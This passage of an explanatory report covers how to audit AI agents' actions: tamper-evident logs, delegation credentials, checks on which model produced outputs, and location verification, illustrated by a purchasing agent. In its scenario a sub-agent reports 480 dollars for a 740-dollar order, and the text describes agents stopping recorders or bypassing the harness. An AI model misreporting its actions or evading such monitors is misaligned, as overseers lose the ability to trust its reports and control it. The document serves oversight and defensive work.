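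The purpose of an action is even harder to establish. Suppose the kernel events show that the sub-agent's machine opened two connections to the supplier. The second could be a duplicate order, a check on delivery or a retry after a network fault. The model's text may explain it, but that text is the agent's own account and has the weaknesses of any self-report. AgentSight's second model can offer an interpretation, but an auditor should keep it separate from the recorded events because another model might produce a different one.

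The operating system also cannot record what happens on other machines. A recorder in the American sandbox could show that the ordering tool connected to Singapore, but not that the supplier accepted the order. If a vendor or cloud host controls the sandbox, the company may not be able to install a recorder there.

### Records that confirm each other

An agent's notes can't confirm its report, since the agent wrote both. If the agent can't write to a recorder, switch it off or bypass it, the agent can't have written the resulting record. This holds whether the agent is deceptive or merely mistaken.

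An agent may be able to stop a recorder that runs outside its harness. Part of AgentSight, for example, is an ordinary program on the agent's machine, and an agent with administrator rights could presumably stop it. This is a risk even though Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they monitor as tamper-proof. The operator can reduce it by denying the agent those rights and sending events to another machine as they occur. The agent might still stop the recorder, but it couldn't remove events already sent. Hash chains would reveal later changes to the stored events, but not that the recorder had missed an event.

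The supplier's record adds so much because the operator may make mistakes or lie. When an agent orders licences, the harness records the number it sent and the supplier records the number it received. If each record is wrong for one order in a hundred, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same order only once in 10,000 orders, and they will agree on the same wrong number even less often. The two parties also have different financial interests. If they later dispute whether the company ordered one licence or two, each would gain from a different answer. A deliberate falsehood is therefore much less likely when both records contain the same number.

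The calculation works only if errors in the two records are unrelated, but errors in the price are related. The 740 dollars in the harness's result field came from the supplier's reply, so if the supplier's system calculated the wrong total, both records would contain the same mistake. Their agreement shows that the figure reached the harness intact, but the company needs the bank's record to find out how much money left its account.

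The company should match the records by order number rather than by time, because the clocks on different machines may disagree. It should check that each successful `place_order` span has a corresponding order at the supplier, and that each order at the supplier has a corresponding span. In the purchasing case, the company expects one refused order and one accepted order on both sides, and a single charge at the bank.

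Suppose the supplier lists another accepted order, which has no span. The sub-agent may have placed it through a script that the harness didn't record, or another agent or an employee may have used the same account. If the operating system's record shows a connection from the sandbox to the supplier around the time of the order, the company should look at what the sub-agent was running. If there was no such connection and the recorder worked throughout, the order came from another machine.

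## How can changes to a record, or gaps in it, be detected?

When the supplier lists an order that is missing from the company's log, either the harness never wrote an entry for it or someone removed the entry later. The company can't tell which from an ordinary log file. Most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Cryptographic methods can expose a removal if the operator sets them up beforehand.

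### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, a program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

*halo-record*, an open-source package that records agents' actions, uses the hash function SHA-256, which always produces a 32-byte output. The first entry has no predecessor, so the package puts 64 zeros in place of the previous hash. It converts each entry to a standard format before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the hash.

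Suppose the sub-agent's log in the purchasing case has three entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier refuses the first order | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | Supplier accepts the second order, 740 dollars | 9c1e | 4b7a |
| 3 | Sub-agent reports a price of 480 dollars | 4b7a | e20d |

An employee now changes 740 to 500 in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets 71f3, which doesn't match the 4b7a in the table. The employee could replace 4b7a with 71f3, but entry 3 still lists 4b7a as the previous hash. Updating that value changes entry 3's own hash too, so the employee has to update the hashes in every later entry as well. The auditor needs no password or key for this check.

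Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way. Removing entries from the end does not, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Without an outside copy of the latest hash, replaying the chain therefore cannot confirm that nobody has truncated the log, although *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that replaying confirms this.

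### Why the log needs a witness

The employee's only obstacle was having more hashes to correct, and an operator who controls the whole file can correct them all. To hide the 740-dollar order, the operator deletes entry 2, replaces the report's previous hash with entry 1's hash, 9c1e, and recomputes the report's own hash. The result is a valid chain of two entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that takes about 48 microseconds to record and chain a typical entry. At that speed, rebuilding a log of 20,000 entries would take about a second.

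According to halo-record's documentation, an operator can delete a bad day's entries and rebuild the chain, but a chain held by the operator still proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. In July 2026, a reader called derdi asked in the discussion below brian_kuan's *Show HN* post why the operator could not also rebuild the chain after an edit. The objection is correct, and Brian Kuan, the package's author, agreed that the protection depends on publishing the state of the chain at intervals.

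A witness does this. It is a party outside the record keeper's control that stores proof of what the record contained at a given time. In halo-record, the witness stores the number of entries and the latest hash, which for the log above would be 3 and e20d. If the operator later deletes entry 2, the log has only two entries. The operator can add a harmless entry to restore the count, but the third hash will no longer be e20d. Once the log has grown to 20,000 entries, the auditor recomputes the chain up to entry 3 and compares its hash with e20d.

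A witness can show that the log changed, but it can't recover a deleted entry. It also can't detect a deletion if the operator removed the entry before the witness received a hash covering it. An operator who expects trouble might therefore delay the next hash, though Kuan points out that the customer would notice a missed date.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness service. One commenter on his post thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation hosts one.

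*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a digital counterpart to the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make later insertions hard to hide, especially if a notary stamps it regularly. A time-stamping service issues numbered certificates to its clients, and each certificate contains information from the one before. Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs and check whether the two match. The service could still fake a certificate by preparing a chain of false ones so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking.

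In Haber and Stornetta's other scheme, a document's hash determines which clients must sign it, so people can't choose friendly witnesses. If half of all clients were dishonest and the scheme required 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about a million versions of a document, on average, to get 20 dishonest signers. An agent's operator could use the log's latest hash to select witnesses in the same way.

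An intruder may alter a log, or the agent itself may do so after gaining administrator rights. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log designed for this case. The logging program protects each entry with a code computed from a secret key, then hashes the key to get the next one and deletes the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an agent that takes over the machine at 14:00 finds the current key but can't compute the earlier ones. It can delete the morning's entries but can't forge replacements that would pass a check on a trusted machine that has the starting key.

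The design does not protect entries written after 14:00. An operator who copied the starting key before the program deleted it could also forge the whole log. If the logging machine has a reliable connection to a trusted one, Schneier and Kelsey recommend simply sending each entry there as it occurs. They also suggest that machines enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the Irish server and the American sandbox did this, anyone rewriting the sandbox's log would have to rewrite the Irish server's log as well. This helps most when different companies run the two machines.

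### Proofs from a Merkle tree

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check only one entry. To connect entry 2 to the hash that the witness holds, the auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes this much shorter. For a log with four entries, the program computes:

- h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, the hashes of the four entries
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
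- the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The witness stores the root, which depends on all four entries. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is among them. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines that with h₃₄. If the result equals the witness's root, entry 2 was in the log in exactly this form when the witness received the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

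Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Fifteen levels of pairing can cover 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries, so a log of 20,000 entries needs at most 15 hashes per proof, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would average about 10,000 hashes, or 320,000 bytes.

The advantage of a tree over a hash chain grows with the size of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a tree over 80 million events. Their program needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that any one event was in the log. That is more than the minimum set of hashes would take up, but a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

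The auditor also has to know that entries have only been added to the log since the last visit. A consistency proof shows that the new log begins with the old one, unchanged. Suppose the witness stored the root of four entries and the log now has eight. The old root should be the hash of the new tree's left half. The operator sends the hash of entries 5 to 8, and the witness combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2, the left half would have a different hash. To pass the check, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

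Most logs don't exactly double in size between visits, so the proof usually needs more hashes. Crosby and Wallach calculate that it would need at most 30 for a log of 20,000 entries.

Crosby and Wallach also describe a tree that would help the company in the purchasing case. Each pair in it includes the largest dollar amount among the entries below, and the hashes cover these amounts. If the auditor asks for all orders above 500 dollars, the operator can skip a branch marked 480 but has to open one marked 740. So the auditor doesn't have to read the whole log to find out whether the reply omits a large order. This works only if whoever entered the order gave the right amount.

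All these proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that if an operator knows nobody will check a particular root, the operator can tamper freely with the entries that only that root covers.

### Two versions of one log

An operator can also keep two logs and show each to different people. Suppose a vendor runs the company's purchasing agent. The vendor gives the finance department the root of a log with the 740-dollar order, and gives an outside auditor the root of a log without it. Both logs have 20,000 entries. Each reader can ask for inclusion and consistency proofs, and all of them will be valid, because each log is consistent with itself.

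The two readers, or their witnesses, can catch the vendor by comparing their roots. An honest log can have only one root at 20,000 entries, so if the vendor signed two different roots at that size, the signatures prove that it kept two versions, although they don't show which is correct. If one reader's root covers 18,000 entries and the other's covers 20,000, they can ask the vendor for a consistency proof between the two. The vendor won't be able to produce one if the logs differ within the first 18,000 entries.

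Crosby and Wallach have clients pass the signed roots on to several auditors, a process they call gossip. At least one honest auditor must check every root. The vendor could also publish each root somewhere all readers will see it, such as a newspaper. Both methods fail if the vendor can isolate readers from each other or send them to different places.

Public logs of this kind already exist for websites. Certificate Transparency records the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. It uses the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach described (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

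### Logging systems for agents in 2026

The Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the information the agent used, its software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the chain of thought, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

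The recorder links entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries. It combines the tree's root with the previous combined root and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain for disputes between companies that never agreed on a witness. They write that if the companies have agreed on one, a cheaper and simpler service may be better, such as a public log or an authority that signs hashes with the time. They did not test the recorder against these alternatives.

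They tested four attacks on an artificial log of 10,000 entries, trying each attack at ten positions. The table shows how many attacks the program detected as they added each part of the recorder.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
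| Showing a second version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The researchers deliberately included that position, so the miss rate of one in ten greatly overstates the chance of missing a change at a random place. It also greatly understates the chance of missing an attacker who rebuilt the chain. A bare chain can't detect a rebuild, so the test attacks evidently left the later hashes alone. The perfect score against a second version was expected, because two different logs will practically never have the same root.

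The measurements of speed and storage are more informative. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the full system adds about 48 microseconds per entry, but that figure is the total time. Plain logging took 20 microseconds, so the system added about 27, which hardly matters for a tool call that contacts another machine. An entry takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. The recorder was also fast when the researchers replayed five real runs of a programming agent, though these contained only 38 entries.

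Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network connected to the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures assume particular fees, which can change quickly.

If an agent takes one action per second, publishing a root for every 100 entries leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected at any time. An agent that places a few orders a day might take weeks to fill a batch, so the company should publish a root at least every hour, even if the batch isn't full.

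Ojewale and colleagues built a system that records decisions about a model, such as who approved a version for use, who allowed an exception to a rule, and when the settings changed. In the purchasing case, it could show who had authorised the agent's configuration, but not what the sub-agent ordered unless somebody added that. People record approvals through a command-line tool, which adds them to the same hash chain as the technical events. A checking program reports the first entry that doesn't fit the chain. The design allows for outside witnesses, but the published program includes only the checker and a chain in a local file. Ojewale and colleagues claim that the overhead is modest but report no measurements.

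halo-record is closer to the Agent Flight Recorder in what it logs. An operator can add it to an agent with one line of code, and it records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It has no published measurements of speed or detection either. To protect confidential data, it stores a hash and a shortened summary of each tool call's arguments instead of the full text. If the summary omits the price, the company must keep the original order somewhere else, or the auditor will have nothing to compare with the hash.

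### What an unchanged log leaves open

If a log passes every check against an honest witness, nobody has changed the entries covered by the witness's hash since the operator committed to it. The check does not establish that the entries were true when the harness wrote them, or that the harness wrote one for every action. John Kelsey acknowledged this limit of his own method in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs work only if the logging machine "is honest when the logs are written". A witness would not have exposed the falsified aider logs, because the harness wrote the false entries before the operator could have committed to a hash of them.

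*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's log to the logbook an aircraft's crew keeps. A real flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The Agent Flight Recorder is still a logbook by that standard, because it runs on the operator's machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of its goals and that it does not record actions that bypass it.

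Sequence numbers can help detect missing entries, depending on who issues them. If the harness numbers its own entries, a jump from 41 to 43 reveals a careless deletion. But an operator who rebuilds the chain can also renumber the entries, and an order from a script that bypassed the harness never had a number.

The supplier's numbers are harder to manipulate. Suppose the supplier numbers the company's orders and prints the number on each confirmation. If the company's log contains confirmations 17 and 19 but not 18, the company can ask what order 18 was, even if a script placed it. The company would not notice that order 20 was missing until confirmation 21 arrived, unless it asked the supplier for the latest number.

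Signed receipts can also reveal orders missing from the log. The supplier could send a receipt for every order to a mailbox that the agent can't access, and the auditor could check each one for a matching log entry. A supplier wants payment for every order it accepts, so it has little reason to withhold a receipt. It could also refuse any order that arrives without an inclusion proof, so that even a script would have to log its order first. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the log of orders to that supplier was complete, unless the supplier was colluding with whoever wanted to hide an order.

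The auditor still has to know which suppliers to ask. The bank statement shows the suppliers the company paid, but not one that gave the agent a free trial. Kuan made a related point when a commenter suggested that vendors commit in advance to a list of what they will deliver. He replied that the list would reveal a missing promised item, but not an action that nobody had put on it.

Some actions involve no other party who could issue a receipt. As derdi pointed out, a vendor could do the agreed work, log it perfectly, and also copy the customer's data. If the vendor copies the data on its own machine and bypasses the recorder, the log will pass every check, and no supplier or bank will have a record that contradicts it.

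## Which agent, which model and which machine acted?

Even a log that nobody has changed may list only "the company's account" as the source of an order. The company still needs separate evidence to establish which agent used the account and with whose permission, whether that agent ran on the model the provider advertises, and which machine sent the request.

### How a shared account hides the agent

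Suppose four agents and two employees of the company use the same password for the supplier's website. The supplier checks the password and records an order for $740. Any of the six could have placed it, and the supplier can't narrow this down, however careful its records are.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is one user's continuous history of interaction, such as a chat session, so for an agent it corresponds roughly to a run. According to the paper, the usual alternatives don't help much because an API token, a kind of password for programs, normally identifies a user or a device, and a user account only separates the AI systems of different users.

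The ID would identify both the system and the instance. Like an agent card, it could link to a description of the system. It could also link to earlier incidents and to the instance that started this one. In one scenario, a user's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam calls. Investigators can follow the links from a sub-agent's call back to the first agent and its user. But the user can break a link by copying the text of one session into another by hand.

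An ID that is only a line of text doesn't prove who sent it, because any program can send the same line. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to another agent's messages. Encrypted connections protect against the first, but preventing the other two requires digital signatures. A sender computes a signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The issuer can sign the ID so that nobody else can invent one, and the agent can sign each request so that nobody can attach its ID to a different message.

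If the sub-agent's run has its own key, it can sign the order together with the time and a number that it uses only once. The supplier can then show which key approved exactly this order, and nobody can place a second order by sending the same message again. The signature still identifies only the key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs and advises investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to keep the secret in a vault and give the agent only a reference to it. Copying the reference gives an attacker nothing usable, but an attacker who controls the agent while it runs could presumably still ask the vault to approve an order.

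### A 500-dollar limit that the supplier can check

An identified agent may still lack permission. Many websites use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service. According to *AI Identity*, the standard assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one delegation, from one program to one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the user's own credential or give it a key with broad powers. If the agent reuses the user's credential, the supplier's log looks as if the user had placed the order in person.

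South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, with three linked credentials:

- A user credential, in which an identity provider such as Google vouches for the user.
- An agent credential, which identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation credential, which the user signs. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the permissions and an expiry time.

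A service can use these to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. In the purchasing case, a manager could sign a delegation for one run, one supplier and at most 500 dollars.

| After the 740-dollar order | Shared account | Signed delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Which run placed it? | One of four agents, or an employee | The run whose key signed the order |
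| Who gave permission? | Unknown | The manager who signed the delegation |
| Where was the limit? | In the agent's instructions | In a credential that the supplier received |
| Could the supplier have refused? | It had no reason to | Yes, because 740 is more than 500 |

A limit in the agent's instructions works only if it survives compaction and the model follows it, whereas the supplier's program just compares two numbers. South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing permissions through rules that ordinary software can read. A language model may help translate "don't spend too much" into such a rule, but the user has to review the result and may miss a mistake.

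The rule has to be precise about whether the limit applies to each order or to the total. If it applies to each order, the agent can place two orders of 370 dollars and pass both checks. If it applies to the total, the supplier has to keep count. If the agent buys from two suppliers, neither sees what it spent at the other, so only the bank or the company's own payment service can enforce the total.

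South and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the outside service to enforce the rule. The supplier might ignore the limit and charge 740 dollars anyway. The company would then be in a much better position than with a shared account, provided it can prove that the supplier received the delegation, for example with a signed receipt. Users may also have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can see which services their agents use.

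In the purchasing case, the manager authorised the agent in Ireland, but its sub-agent in the United States placed the order. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the whole chain of delegations and would forbid an agent to pass on more authority than it received. The Irish agent could give its sub-agent a limit of 300 dollars but not 800. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person. The IETF draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz covers records for an auditor, who would check them only after the supplier had decided whether to accept the order. Until a standard exists, the company could send all orders through its own purchasing service, which would hold the supplier's password and record which run requested each order.

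### Remote attestation of the model

The company may have tested one model and received another. Providers can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits. Mistakes can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of vendors serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference version. It also mentions a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and at times made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

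One way to check the model is remote attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that modern AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. To attest to software as well, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old statement.
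2. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with its key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects.

The hash in the attestation must cover the model's weights, or the attestation only identifies the program that runs the model. The attested machine must also sign each reply, or the provider could attest to one machine and answer from another.

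Attestation doesn't require the verifier to have the model's weights, which makes it attractive when developers keep the weights secret. The verifier still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of the key and whoever supplied the expected hash. Attestation has no error rate in the statistical sense, and if somebody has extracted the key, every false statement will pass.

Some systems use trusted hardware only to check calculations done elsewhere. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) lets an untrusted graphics processor (GPU) do the heavy calculation and checks its results in a protected part of another processor. With a model of 14 billion weights, the checks ran about 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculation in the protected part. They caught every error that the researchers injected and rejected no untampered result, but each check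 was repeated only ten times. The checks allowed deviations of up to twice the largest seen in untampered runs, so a manipulation smaller than that could pass.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A verifier who has the weights can also run the model again to check its output. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers that its developers did not control, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

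INTELLECT-2 used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As the model runs, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier later feeds the same text through the same model and compares the values. The method uses the largest values because rounding errors affect them less.

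The main test counts how many of the 128 values disagree in their exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 disagreements. There were at least 67 when the provider had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 with a different model. With the limit set at 38, the method made no errors. The lack of errors on honest runs is weaker evidence because the researchers set the limits after looking at some of the same data, but the gap between the honest runs and the altered prompts is large. For a model with 13 billion weights, creating the fingerprint took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds.

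The more serious weakness is that the fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. An employee who typed "accept the support contract" into a transcript could do the same. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also write the text with a cheap model and use the advertised one only for the fingerprints.

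Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of each token. At every step the model gives each possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. These random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them, so a verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice. If the verifier would have picked token *v* and the provider reports token *p*, the difference is

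δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here ℓ is the model's score, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters. Suppose T is 1, "accept" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "decline" has a score of 4.6 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the verifier expects "decline". If the provider reports "accept", δ is 0.2. If the provider reports the token the verifier expects, δ is zero.

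In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. One small difference may be due to rounding, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, in which the provider stores the model's working memory with fewer digits. When they pooled honest runs on two kinds of GPU, the test could not reliably detect a small change in temperature in one of the three models. It could when the verifier's equipment matched the provider's.

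Token-DiFR is good at showing that a provider has served the wrong model all month, but it is much weaker evidence about a single licence order, which might be only 50 tokens long. A forged word might stand out if the genuine model gives it a very low score, but not if the model gave "accept" and "decline" almost the same score. Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed internal values, which revealed 4-bit weights within two tokens, but like TOPLOC's fingerprints, these don't show who chose the words.

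Random sampling has a similar effect. If an auditor rechecks 5% of replies, a provider that uses a cheaper model for 60 of them has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of escaping every check. A provider that alters only the reply that led to the order has a 95% chance of escaping, even if rechecking always detects an altered reply.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

These methods need tolerances because computers round after each calculation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. A language model performs billions of such calculations, and once a tiny difference changes one token, all the tokens after it may change too.

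GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on their design, their software and how many requests they process together, and the order can change a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

Engineers can force the same order of addition for every batch size, but this reduces throughput, and published figures disagree on how much. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a loss of about 61.5% in the first version and 34% after another team's improvements. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites about 20% for the same approach. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of GPU, but only for one type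 of layer.

Cankaya argues that the provider doesn't need to force the order if it records the conditions. In tests with unmodified software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the provider only has to log one number at each step, the batch size. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four GPU types on an ordinary processor, though mostly for individual parts of a small model. If this holds up at scale, an auditor could demand an exact match, and a provider could no longer blame a suspicious difference on rounding.

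None of this helps the company in the purchasing case if the weights are secret. It could ask for an auditor with access to them, or for a check inside protected hardware, as in the system described in *EigenAI* (2026). It can also test the service from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collects many one-token answers to a set of questions and compares their frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the model. This test can show that the service probably runs the advertised model today, but it can't show which model wrote last month's order.

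### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular output came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the weights. After answering, it computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, produce this reply. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the calculation. A proof that reveals nothing beyond this claim is called zero-knowledge. The verifier relies on mathematical assumptions and correct software, but not on the provider or a chip maker. Anyone can confirm that the commitment belongs to the named model if the weights are public. If they are secret, the verifier learns only that the provider used the same weights each time.

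The obstacle has been cost. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. (Ong and colleagues list this as the time to check a proof, which seems to be a mix-up: *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check with a model about half the size.)

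Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes more than 40 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds. Solberg calculates that a false proof has a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing, or about one in 10³¹, so programming errors are the more realistic worry. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems, which puts Sable at the fast end.

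Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that every machine gets the same result, but the modified model's top-ranked next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve this version from the start, since it can't prove afterwards what the ordinary version did. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights.

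FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, a competitor, it works with a model of 400 billion weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, however, each proof covers only one token, and it does not check random choices between tokens.

Proving an entire agent run would be expensive. Sable would need about five hours and 13 dollars to prove 200 steps of 4,096 tokens each, and many agents have far longer contexts. It would make more sense to prove only the step that placed the disputed order. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends random prompts and demands a proof after the reply arrives, so the provider can't prepare for the check.

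Proving only part of the calculation also reduces the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides one pass through a model with 70 billion weights into 163 pieces, has the provider commit to all of them and proves five. Checking took 46 seconds. If the five were chosen at random, a provider that falsified a single piece would have only about a 3% chance of being caught. The whole procedure still took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in a form suitable for proofs.

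### Where the action happened

"Where did the agent act?" can refer to at least three places. The model runs in the provider's data centre, which may be in a country the company was never told about. The sub-agent's harness runs in the American sandbox. The effect occurs in Singapore, where the supplier accepts the order. Proving one of these locations doesn't prove the others, and the agent's own statement about its location doesn't prove any of them.

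The speed of light provides a bound that no software can evade. A verifier sends a random number to a machine, which signs it and returns it. If the exchange takes time *t*, the signal has covered the distance *d* twice in at most that time. With *c* as the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, this gives

2*d* ≤ *c* × *t*, so *d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds comes from at most about 1,500 kilometres away. If the machine spends some of that time signing, it must be even closer. If a verifier in Dublin receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the machine is within 600 kilometres. A machine in Virginia, more than 5,000 kilometres away, would need at least 33 milliseconds.

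The reply time gives only a maximum distance to the server. A reply after 40 milliseconds may come from another continent or from a busy server next door. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several servers in known places, and warns that attackers can fake GPS signals. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) uses three verifiers around the claimed location and estimates that the delay at the edges of the network is about 5 milliseconds, which alone adds 750 kilometres to the maximum distance.

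Timing checks are less precise over mobile networks because delays vary more. According to *5G CATS* (2026), honest replies over ordinary 5G take between 27 and 57 milliseconds. A verifier has to allow for the slowest honest replies, and each extra millisecond lets an attacker relay the exchange through about 100 kilometres of optical fibre, rather than 150, because light is slower in fibre. In simulation, a low-delay 5G service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, which let the verifier reject every exchange sent through a 300-kilometre relay. Honest chips also failed some rounds, so the scheme in *5G CATS* suspends a failing chip's work until it passes again instead of erasing its key.

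Much of this research aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips, so it focuses on where the chip is, which is only a small part of establishing where an agent acted. The measurement sets an upper limit on the distance to whatever holds the key that signed the reply. If somebody has copied the key to a small computer in Dublin, that computer can answer in 4 milliseconds while the model and harness run in Virginia. Attestation can help if it shows that the key can't leave the chip and that the harness runs on the same machine. Even then, the harness may call a model in another country and send an order to a third.

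The measurement also applies only to the moment of the exchange. An operator can move a program to another data centre within minutes, so a reply from Dublin on Friday is poor evidence of where an order came from on Tuesday. To connect the two, the company would need regular measurements and an order signed with the same key.

### A wrong order with valid proofs

The order can include the 260-dollar support contract that nobody wanted even if the manager's delegation is genuine, the sub-agent's key signed the order, a proof shows that the advertised model wrote the tool call, and the harness ran on an attested machine in the United States.

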